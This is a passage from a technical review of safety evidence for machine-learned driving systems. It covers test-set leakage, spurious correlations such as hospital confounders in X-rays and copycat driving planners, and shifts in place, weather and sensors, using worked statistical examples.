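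Their result gives limited reassurance to developers of a braking system. Researchers competing on ImageNet mostly learned one overall score per network from 50,000 images. A team that watches the video of every missed child in a set of 300 encounters learns a lot about a small set, so it is closer to Dwork and colleagues' analyst, who used the test set to judge thousands of separate columns.

### Networks trained on public data

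Developers increasingly start from a large network that another company has already trained, and they may not know which images that company used. KITTI, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 are public, so the company may have trained the network on the same images that the developers plan to use for testing.

Abbaspour and colleagues mention membership inference as a way to detect whether vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions, have seen test data in training. A membership test looks for signs that a network was trained on particular samples, such as unusually high confidence on them compared with similar samples it cannot have seen. They describe the method as a starting point and give no figures for how much test data these models have seen or how often the method detects it. A safety argument cannot rely on a negative result without evidence of how often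 the test misses contamination.

A stronger remedy is to test on unpublished recordings that the developers made after the supplier finished training. Those images cannot be in the training data, but other images of the same streets may be, and in the mapping study, training on other recordings of the same streets inflated the scores. Developers could reduce this risk by recording on private test tracks or new roads, though these may not resemble the operating domain.

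### A procedure for keeping the sets apart

EASA's guidance treats independent sampling of the data sets separately from representativeness. Stefani and colleagues assumed independent sampling when they compared their collision-avoidance data with target distributions, so an applicant would need other evidence for it. Developers could gather that evidence in five steps.

| Step | Cost | Evidence for the safety argument |
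|---|---|---|
| Divide the data by drive, place, date and vehicle | Many recordings fit neither set | The result applies to new streets, days and vehicles |
| Search for near-copies across the sets | Computing time, and people to check the pairs | The number of copies found and removed |
| Have a separate team collect and keep the test set | A second crew with its own annotators | Developers could not adapt the network to the test samples |
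| Seal the set and limit the number of uses | A larger set, and no details about failures | A stated limit on the chance that a bad version passes |
| Collect a new set once developers have examined a failure | The full price of another test set | The repaired version passed on samples its developers had not seen |

Splitting the data by several properties at once leaves much of it unusable. Suppose developers reserve a fifth of the places, a fifth of the dates and a fifth of the vehicles for testing, and these combine evenly in 100,000 recorded encounters. Only 800 encounters are new in all three respects, and 51,200 are free for training. The other 48,000 share at least one property with each set, so they can't go in either. It may be cheaper to collect the training data first and then send a different car to new places for the test data.

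Developers can search for near-copies with perceptual hashes, short codes that stay almost the same when an image is resized or slightly brightened. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work that used these hashes to look for leakage in the driving datasets KITTI and Cirrus. Developers can also compare the images' embeddings and inspect the closest pairs. Neither method reliably finds the same street photographed from the other direction at night. To find such images, developers can compare the car's recorded positions, as Lilja and colleagues did.

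Kapoor and Narayanan point out that competitions already have outsiders prepare the data and do the scoring, and that participants can't see the test set until the end. In safety work, a separate test team also has to choose its own data sources. If both teams take their pedestrians from one simulator catalogue, as happened with SMIRK, people missing from the training set will also be missing from the test set, and both sets will contain any confounder in the source.

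A sealed test set can be used more than once if the developers learn very little each time. Dwork and colleagues show that if all earlier answers fit into k yes-or-no bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 after ten unrestricted pass-or-fail answers. But if the developers stop at the first pass, only failures can precede a later attempt, so they could have planned every attempt in advance. Five attempts can then each have a 1% chance of wrongly passing, which keeps the total chance to at most 5%. If the limit is 1% of pedestrians missed, each attempt needs 459 encounters without a miss instead of 299, and all five can use the same 459.

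Responsible engineers want to know which pedestrians the system missed. Once they have looked, the test set becomes development data and they need a new one. Using a new set for each of five attempts takes up to 2,295 encounters if the chance of wrongly passing stays at 1% per attempt. Allowing a 5% chance per attempt would require fewer encounters, but a detector that never improved would then have a 23% chance of passing at least once.

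The new set might also be easier than the old one, since details of selection strongly affected scores on the rebuilt ImageNet sets. The separate team can check for this by also running the failed version on the new set. If the failed version now passes, the new result is weak evidence that the repair worked.

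## Spurious correlations and hidden confounders

A test set can have the same flaw as the training set even if they share no street, date or vehicle, if both were collected in the same way. Suppose a crew records pedestrians mainly at marked crossings, because that is where its cars encounter them. Most images of people will then include white stripes, while posts and bins will rarely appear on stripes. Training reinforces whatever helps the network reproduce the labels, so the detector may learn that an upright shape on white stripes is a person and that an upright shape anywhere else probably isn't.

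The stripes are a confounder, a feature that occurs with the label in the data without causing it. Researchers call the link between stripes and people a "spurious correlation". They call a network's reliance on such a link "shortcut learning".

### People away from the crossing

Say 95% of the pedestrians in the collection are at crossings. The detector finds 99% of them but only 60% of the people elsewhere, so its recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) is

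0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

An independent test set from the same collection also has 95% of its pedestrians at crossings, so it gives 97% too. That figure is correct for the collection, but in a town where half the pedestrians cross elsewhere, recall falls to

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%

and the detector misses about one pedestrian in five instead of one in 34.

The gap between 99% and 60% does not prove that the detector relies on the stripes. People away from crossings may be farther off or partly hidden, or the training data may contain too few of them. To find the cause, developers have to test the detector on the same person with and without stripes.

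### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on other patients from both places and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

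| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on X-rays from both hospitals together than on those from either one because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Recognising the hospital is therefore enough to rank most pairs of patients correctly. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares, without using any sign of disease. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

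Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on patients from its training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on patients from its training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease raised the internal score and lowered the external one.

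Using data from a single hospital would not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department had portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart in every test image. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Labelling widened the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

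In the data for early COVID-19 detectors, confounders were even more strongly linked to the label. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonias taken before the disease appeared. Anything that changed between the two periods, including scanners and image processing, therefore correlates with the label. The paper also reports that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined COVID-19 detectors with maps of influential pixels and with image-generating networks. They found that the detectors had learned shortcuts and classified most images based on regions outside the lungs.

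### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then marked the drains throughout the test set and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

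The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish.

A model can do badly on a subgroup even without a confounder. A hip fracture detector in the same study found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are rare and hard to see. Developers who find a weak subgroup still have to work out the cause, because adding images of subtle fractures might help, but adding X-rays with drains would strengthen the shortcut.

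### Driving networks that continue what the car is already doing

Some driving networks learn by copying what a human driver did in recordings. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network whose camera image includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can copy the braking in the recordings by responding to the light instead of to pedestrians. Held-out recordings don't reveal this, because a human is driving in those too and the light still accompanies the braking. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so it never starts to brake.

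The car's recent motion can have the same effect as the light. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment that compared two networks driving in a video game. The network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than the one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, although both averages varied widely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem because the network repeats the driver's previous action.

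Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a spurious correlation in a network trained to drive in a simulator. A car that is standing still at one moment is nearly always standing still at the next, so the network learned that low speed means not accelerating. It would stop at a red light and fail to start again. More recordings of the same kind strengthened this false link. As the training data increased from 2 hours to 100, a larger share of drives failed in this way, and the best results in most tests came from only 10 hours.

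In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues went further and used a small network with no camera input, only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a command such as "turn left". On the nuScenes driving dataset, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. About 74% of the data is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right.

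Li and colleagues then tested VAD itself. Replacing all its camera images with blank ones raised its distance error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, while halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. They conclude that blank images leave its planning largely unaffected, which is true of the distance error. But the rate of planned collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate of paths crossing the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. The cameras did contribute to safety, but the usual distance score barely reflected this.

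Researchers responded with harder tests, but Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) show in *Driving on Memory* that a similar weakness remains in one of them. They replaced the current camera images of a planner called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. The planner then had the road layout and the car's own motion, but no information about the traffic around it.

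| Test | With cameras | With stored information only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, 4-second plans on recorded scenes (score out of 100) | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Bench2Drive, whole routes in a simulator (share completed successfully) | 30.5% | 9.5% |
| RealEngine, 21 scenes with inserted road users (score out of 100) | 53.8 | 28.1 |

The human driver scores 94.8 on NAVSIM, so a planner with no view of the current traffic comes within four points of a person, partly because a car already braking at the start of a four-second scene usually has to keep braking. A high NAVSIM score is therefore little evidence that a planner reacts to traffic. DrivoR does use its cameras, since it does much better with them when other road users get in the way.

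Planners that also process language may rely on further shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that these models drive better in simulators, but that nobody can yet tell whether they do so by understanding causes or by using regularities in the language.

### Equal scores, different networks

Two versions of the pedestrian detector could have the same recall on the collected data and behave very differently elsewhere:

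| Recall | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| At crossings | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Away from crossings | 60.0% | 96.1% |
| In the collection (95% at crossings) | 97.05% | 97.05% |
| In a town with half at crossings | 79.5% | 96.6% |

If the developers judge versions only by their overall recall on data from the collection, they have no reason to prefer version B. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that score about equally well on such data. The random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the order of the training images, may determine which of these networks the developers get. D'Amour and colleagues retrained practical systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only choices of this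 kind. In every application, networks with equivalent scores differed under stress tests.

They distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect of being cancerous, and one cancer detector relied heavily on the marks. The doctor's judgement may rest on information that is not in the photograph, so a network that ignores the ink cannot reach the best score on that data. All networks trained well on it should have the same defect, and developers have to change the data to fix it. When the training procedure is underspecified, a network without the defect can score just as well, and developers can look for it by training several versions and stress-testing each one.

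The driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues fit this pattern. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds failed in different ways in dense traffic, one by hitting other vehicles and the other by stopping too often. The researchers estimated that the success rate could change by up to 42% with the seed. Strict underspecification also requires the two networks to score equally on held-out recordings, and the researchers did not report whether the networks did.

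In a safety argument, a stress test therefore supports claims only about the specific network tested. If the developers retrain on the same data with another seed, they have to repeat the stress test, even if the ordinary test score has not changed.

### Ways to find a confounder

**Testing at another site.** Zech and colleagues found the hospital confounder because none of the training data came from Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885, and a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. Testing at a new site also can't expose a confounder that is present at every site. Most hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs could do well at all of them. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may generalise and still have little clinical use.

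**Examining subgroups.** Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding subgroups, two of which rely on people. Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set, but they will leave out any they don't think of. A reviewer can instead look for a pattern in the network's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains. This works best when the pattern is visible and common. In the crossing example, only 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians are away from crossings, but they would account for 20 of the roughly 30 that the network misses. A reviewer would probably notice that.

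A program can also group the images automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted images with similar network embeddings into two to five clusters. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors showed drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the known subgroups. The method can find only differences that show up in the embedding, and a person still has to recognise what the images in each cluster have in common.

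None of these methods works if the data contain no counterexamples. For example, if every pedestrian in the data is at a crossing, the methods cannot show whether the network detects pedestrians elsewhere.

Ranking patients by hospital, planning from the car's speed and driving from stored information all measure how much of a score can be achieved without the intended evidence. Developers of a pedestrian detector could do the same by painting the people out of the images and training a separate network to predict where they had been. If that network does well, the surroundings reveal where people are, and the detector's test score needs support from other evidence. The result would not show whether the detector itself uses the surroundings.

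Developers can erase the stripes from an image, change nothing else, and check whether the detector still finds the person. D'Amour and colleagues call such comparisons contrastive evaluations. They come closest to showing what causes an output, but only for cues that somebody already suspects. The editing may leave traces that affect the network. A simulator avoids this, but its images are less realistic. A detector might also accept either stripes or a traffic light as a sign of a person. Erasing only one from an image that contains both would then change nothing, even though the detector relies on these cues.

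*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) presents a check for trained planners that needs no retraining. It measures how heavily a planner relies on each element of the scene and flags heavy reliance on elements that a physical model rates as irrelevant. The results depend on the accuracy of the physical model, because the check misses reliance on any element wrongly rated as relevant.

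Planners trained by imitation also need tests in which their own actions change what happens next. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that planners that rely on spurious correlations have low errors on recordings but perform badly once they are in control.

### Ways to break the link

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which the cue and the label are no longer correlated. A crew could stage equal numbers of pedestrians crossing on and away from stripes, and also record empty crossings. When Zech and colleagues trained a network on groups with equal disease rates, its AUC in Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.641 for the network trained on the most unequal groups, though both figures are uncertain because there were few cases. Balancing removes only the correlations that developers target, and staging can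 introduce new ones, for example if all the staged pedestrians wear the same reflective vests.

If new recordings are too expensive, developers can reweight the data they have. With 9,500 pedestrians at crossings and 500 elsewhere, weighting each of the 500 by a factor of 19 gives both groups the same influence on training. Reweighting adds no variety, so a large network may memorise those 500 people.

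Another option is to train for the worst group. Instead of the average error over all images, this method minimises

max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average error in group g. The network then improves only by doing better on whichever group is currently worst, with no need to choose weights. But a large network can reach almost zero error on every training image, and at that point no group is worst and the method has little left to correct. Developers can respond by stopping training early or limiting the network's freedom, and by choosing between versions according to the worst group in a separate development set. Both reweighting and worst-group training require someone to have named the groups and labelled the images accordingly. Automatic clusters can replace the labels, as long as they separate the right images.

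Developers can also withhold the cue, for instance by masking the dashboard. This is harder when the cue carries useful information. Codevilla and colleagues point out that a network that isn't given the car's speed cannot learn when to brake or accelerate to reach a desired speed. They kept the speed as an input and also trained the network to estimate it from the camera image, so that it would learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going. Success rates rose, but some cars still failed to move again after stopping.

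De Haan and colleagues instead use experiments to choose which inputs to withhold. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, then let it drive with different subsets and keep the one that produces the best driving. Alternatively, they ask a human expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. Recordings alone can't show which inputs to withhold, so developers need a simulator or an expert to consult.

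Other remedies change the network's design or training. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates the part of a planner that interprets the scene from the part that handles the car's own motion, and *CausalVAD* (2026) adds a correction for confounders during training. The leading planning scores reported for the 2025 design come from nuScenes recordings, where Li and colleagues had shown that speed alone is nearly enough to score well. Those scores are therefore weak evidence that the remedy works, and evidence that the planner relies less on speed matters more.

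More detailed labels can help too. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that marking findings in detail on chest X-rays, instead of giving each X-ray a single label, improved diagnosis, especially on external data. Pedestrian detectors already learn from boxes around people, but they also process the pixels around each box, so they may still rely on stripes.

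### After a search that finds nothing

Suppose the developers erase the stripes under 299 pedestrians from independent encounters, and the detector still finds all of them. They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that erasing the stripes would make the detector lose fewer than 1% of the pedestrians it finds in encounters of that kind. To claim this for ten suspected cues with 95% joint confidence, they need 528 encounters per cue, again with no missed pedestrians. They also have to argue that the edited images are realistic enough.

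Developers cannot claim that their data contain no confounders. Nobody at Mount Sinai had listed the scanner manufacturer as a possible confounder, and Zech and colleagues discovered it only by looking through the images after a network had distinguished images from different departments. But developers can state in the safety argument which cues they tested, how they chose them, which sites the data came from, and which subgroups were too small to judge.

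The developers can also test their search by planting a confounder. One team darkens a corner of most training images that contain a pedestrian and of few that do not, retrains the detector, and gives it to a second team without telling them about the change. If the second team misses the dark corner, its failure to find confounders in the real detector is weak evidence that there are none. Finding the corner makes that evidence stronger, though mainly for confounders about as visible and common as the planted one.

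## Changes of place, season and sensors between collection and operation

A detector that doesn't rely on false cues can still fail when conditions change. Its developers may collect most of their data in one region, in summer and with one camera, and then sell the system in other countries, for use in winter and with a newer model of the camera. Conditions can also change without any decision by the developers, for example when a camera mounting comes loose or an owner takes a car built for American roads to Britain.

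### What can change

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs such as images changes, from label shift, where the distribution of correct answers changes, and concept shift, where the probability of each correct answer for a given input changes.

| Kind of shift | Driving example | What the argument must show |
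|---|---|---|
| Covariate: different inputs | A detector trained by day works at night | The network performs well on the new inputs themselves |
| Label: different frequency of classes | A car moves from a town centre to a suburb with few pedestrians | Error rates hold for each class separately, and the developers have recalculated the totals |
| Concept: a different answer to the same input | The same empty road calls for keeping right in Boston and left in Singapore | Someone has established the right answers in the new setting |

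Label shift can make a detector's scores misleading even when the detector works as before. Suppose that one roadside object in ten is a pedestrian in the collected data, and that a certain score from the detector means a 90% chance of a pedestrian. The odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 9 before the score and 9 to 1 after it, so the score multiplies the odds by 81. In a suburb where one object in a hundred is a pedestrian, the same score gives odds of 81 to 99, or a 45% chance. The detector misses the same share of pedestrians, but more of its detections are false.

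No amount of old data can reveal a concept shift, because its labels are wrong for the new setting. Moving a system to a new setting in practice usually involves all three kinds of shift.

### Small cars in Germany, large ones in America

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar detectors on each of five public driving datasets and tested them on the others. KITTI was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and Waymo's dataset was recorded in three American areas. A detection counted only if its three-dimensional box had an intersection over union above 0.7 with the labelled box. The table gives average precision for clearly visible cars within 30 metres.

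| | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Average size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Cars in the training data resized, then further training | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Further training on 10 labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| Trained on the local dataset | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The detectors mostly found the cars but drew inaccurate boxes around them. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap to 0.4 on KITTI, detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. When they kept each detected car's position but gave its box the true size, the KITTI detector's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

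A lidar scans a car from one side, so the network has to estimate the car's length from its training data. The same points on a rear bumper may belong to a four-metre hatchback in Germany and a five-metre pickup truck in the United States. This is a concept shift for the length of the bounding box, and it explains why training on the German labels led the network to predict the wrong lengths.

The resizing method needs only the average car size in the new country, which developers can get from sales figures. They resize the labelled cars in the old data, including the lidar points on them, by the difference in average size, and then train the detector further on the resized data. Adding the same difference to the detector's predictions instead often makes them worse, because the detector has already adjusted partly to the new cars.

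The correction closed a little over half of the gap in both columns. Wang and colleagues studied only cars, so the result provides little evidence about pedestrians, whose poses and clothing vary more than their size does.

### Boston and Singapore

The nuScenes dataset covers Boston and Singapore, so researchers can train a planner in one city and test it in the other. *RoCA* (2025) tested this in both directions, on scenes where the car has to turn. Its new training method gave better results in the unfamiliar city than ordinary training did, and adding human drivers' paths from that city improved the planners further.

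To measure how much performance a network loses in a new city, researchers need to know how well a network trained there performs. *CityGen* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests two networks in Boston, one trained only on data from Singapore and the other on data from both cities.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) covers four cities from another dataset, nuPlan. Further training on Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but not Singapore, reduced a planner's sideways error in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, which is still wider than a lane. In a smaller comparison on 50 scenes per city, the error in Singapore was 5.93 metres when the further training left out Singapore, and 5.40 metres when it included Singapore but left out Boston. The error varied between scenes by more than six metres either way, so the experiment does not show that local data would have solved the problem.

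Data from elsewhere can help too. In *DeepUrban* (2026), adding drone recordings of Munich traffic to the nuScenes training data reduced errors by up to 44% when predicting how road users in nuScenes would move. The study also found that adding recordings from the region of use improved results there.

Researchers disagree about how much planners depend on having seen a place before. One team removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, the camera-based planner that could almost match its own score from stored information, and found no drop in its score. They concluded that memorised places were an unlikely explanation for its performance. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) divided the data by location and found that overlap between training and test locations raised the scores of every sensor-based model tested, including DrivoR. The results may differ partly because removing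 one city leaves any overlap in the remaining cities.

### Fog, night, rain and snow

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 images of Swiss roads for *ACDC*, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. They drove each route again in clear daylight, so that annotators could use the clear images to identify dark or snow-covered patches. Labelling every pixel of an image took 3.3 hours on average. They also kept the training, validation and test images geographically apart.

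The task is to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. The score is the intersection over union averaged over the classes. HRNet, a leading network at the time, scored 80.4 when trained and tested on Cityscapes, whose images show clear daytime weather.

| Network | Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet (2021) | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
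| RefineNet (2021) | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| SET (2025) | Cityscapes, after large-scale pretraining | 80.1 | 57.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |
| HRNet (2021) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

Training on only 1,600 labelled images of the difficult conditions recovered most of the loss. An HRNet trained on both datasets scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so the extra conditions did not make it worse in clear weather. The losses reflect more than weather, because ACDC was also recorded in another country with another camera.

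The third row comes from *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025). SET builds on DINOv2, a large network first trained on unlabelled photographs and then on labelled street scenes. The 2021 and 2025 scores may not come from the same ACDC images, so the comparison is rough, but a difference in images would not explain a gain of 30 points or more. Scores are still lowest at night. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of networks trained on images from a computer game and tested on real streets, shows a similar gain. An older method averages 40.6, and those built on large pretrained networks reach 64 to 66. Not every recent method does well, and *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) reports poor results in rain and snow for a network trained on Cityscapes.

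The unlabelled photographs used to pretrain large networks probably include snow and darkness, so these results don't show that a network copes with conditions absent from all its data.

Different winter conditions affect a pedestrian detector differently. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of one network for each condition. Scores for the class "person" were 78 in snow, 67 at night and 54 in fog. The fog score was probably lowest because fog removes the contrast of small, distant figures. Snow made it harder to tell road from pavement. The copy trained on snow scored 70.5 on snow but only 38.0 at night.

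ACDC keeps the conditions separate, so it has no snow at night. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes the Canadian CADC dataset as the first driving dataset to focus on snow. A developer who wants to cover a northern winter also needs data from dark, snowy evenings, because separate scores for snow and night don't show how a detector handles both together.

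### A new camera, lidar or vehicle

Changing the sensor changes the input even when the street stays the same. A 1.7-metre pedestrian 50 metres away is about 70 pixels tall in the front camera of Waymo's dataset, which has a focal length of 2,059 pixels, and 29 pixels tall in the front camera of Lyft's, which has a focal length of 844 pixels. If a detector learned from Waymo's images to judge distance by height in pixels, and was not corrected for the new camera, it would place the pedestrian in Lyft's image 122 metres away. A braking system that reacts within 50 metres would not brake for that pedestrian.

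The height of the camera matters in the same way. On a flat road, a network can judge distance by how far below the horizon a person's feet appear. If such a network is trained with a camera 1.3 metres above the road in a car, then used with one at 2 metres in a van, it will place someone 50 metres away at 32.5 metres. The van would brake too early, while a car using a network trained in a van would brake too late.

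In *MAGneT-3D*, Kotb, Meier and colleagues (2026) trained camera-only detectors on one dataset and tested them on others from the United States, Singapore and China. Their percentage score combines how well a detector finds objects with how accurately it places them. The existing detector StreamPETR, trained on nuScenes, scored 28.5 on that dataset and averaged 12.1 on three others. Their own design scored 32.9 and 18.6. These losses are still large, though better results may be possible with a large pretrained network, which they did not use.

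Part of StreamPETR's performance loss comes from the camera's field of view. The detector starts its search from positions learned in training and fixed afterwards. After training on nuScenes, whose front camera covers 70 degrees, it placed its detections within 72.6 degrees on the Chinese dataset ONCE, where the labelled objects span 92.3 degrees. Pedestrians stepping in from the side would be in the part it left out. The new design chooses its starting positions from each image, and its detections spanned 99.2 degrees. It also corrects for focal length in two places. Removing one correction lowered the average score on the other datasets from 18.6 to 14.8, and removing the other lowered it to 12.7.

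For lidar, the sensor in use can matter more than the sensor in the training data. The lidar in nuScenes has 32 beams, and Waymo's lidar records about ten times as many points per car. A detector that Wang and colleagues trained on nuScenes had an average precision of 40.7% on nuScenes itself but 68.2% on Waymo, for locating cars from above at moderate difficulty. The Waymo-trained detector scored 28.9% on nuScenes. Developers who replace a good lidar with a cheaper one therefore can't rely on having trained with the better one.

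### Arguing that old results still apply

Developers can start by comparing the places, times and sensors in their data with those the system will have in operation. In this invented example, the numbers are counts of pedestrian encounters, and the cars will be sold with camera B.

| | Camera A, summer | Camera A, winter | Camera B, summer | Camera B, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Sweden | 6,000 | 1,500 | 400 | 0 |
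| Northern Sweden | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four cells for camera B are empty. For each one, the developers can record new data, exclude the case from the operating domain, or argue that results from another cell apply. They could support an argument about the camera by driving with both cameras side by side and comparing misses on the same people. But for northern winters they would need arguments about region, season and camera at the same time. If camera B raises the miss rate from 1% to 1.5% and winter raises it from 1% to 2%, the developers cannot calculate the miss rate for camera B in winter from these figures alone.

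A small local test is the most direct check. If the detector finds all the pedestrians in 59 independent local encounters, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. This test is too small to establish a 1% limit, but it would expose a severe drop in performance. A detector with a 10% miss rate would pass only about once in 500 tries. If the miss rate had risen from 1% to 2%, the detector would still pass 30% of the time, and if it had stayed at 1%, the detector would fail almost half the time. The developers therefore have to choose the pass criterion and the number of encounters before the test, based on how large an increase in the miss rate they need to detect.

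Learning theory offers bounds that need no labelled local data. The simplest is

error in use ≤ error in the old setting + D

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two settings give to any event. The bound holds, but it assumes that the network fails wherever the settings differ. The detector that misses 1.08% of pedestrians with 2% of encounters at night, and 2.0% with a quarter at night, shows how loose this is. D is 23 points, so the bound allows 24%.

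For whole images, D is usually close to its maximum of 1, as with the network that recognised the hospital behind more than 99.9% of chest X-rays. If a program can tell two sources apart with 99.9% accuracy on each, D is at least 0.998, and the bound permits almost any error. The same would happen with images from two cameras.

A refined version counts only differences that affect networks of the chosen design:

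error in use ≤ error in the old setting + D′ + λ

D′ is the largest change, from the old setting to the new, in how often two such networks disagree. λ is the lowest total error that any one such network could reach across both settings. Large networks are so flexible that two of them can agree on every old image and disagree on most new ones, so D′ is also near 1. Calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, and λ is large if there has been a concept shift. A bound of this kind can help compare two designs, but it cannot support a 1% limit.

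Developers can also predict performance outside their data from performance inside it. On the rebuilt ImageNet test sets, the ranking of the networks hardly changed, so a score on the old set predicted the new one well. This method requires several networks with scores in both settings, and it fails if they respond differently to the change. In Kotb and colleagues' results, two detectors trained on Waymo scored 39.6 and 39.3 on Waymo but 7.1 and 19.5 on Lyft. In the ACDC tests, HRNet was the best of four networks when all were trained on ACDC, but fourth of five when they were trained only on Cityscapes. If a trend holds for a mild change, such as new photographs chosen by the same procedure, that is weak evidence that it will hold for a new lens or a first winter.

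### Opening service in a new city

Robotaxi companies face these questions each time they expand. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it uses high-definition maps to "jump-start our validation process", so that it can carry riders without a driver from the first trip. The car uses the map as another input and its sensors for anything new, such as a detour.

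A map gives the car the road layout of a new place before it arrives, but doesn't cover local pedestrians, driving habits or snow. Waymo gives other reasons to expect its system to cope with such changes. The system combines cameras with lidar and radar, and radar still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures the cameras. A separate program checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Written rules are a sensible answer to some concept shifts, because engineers can change a rule for a new city without collecting new examples. Waymo also runs simulations in which other traffic reacts to its car.

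These are the company's own descriptions of a method, and they don't prove a result for any one city. A safety argument for a first winter would need the number of local encounters in snow and darkness, the pass criterion and the result.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs on the road

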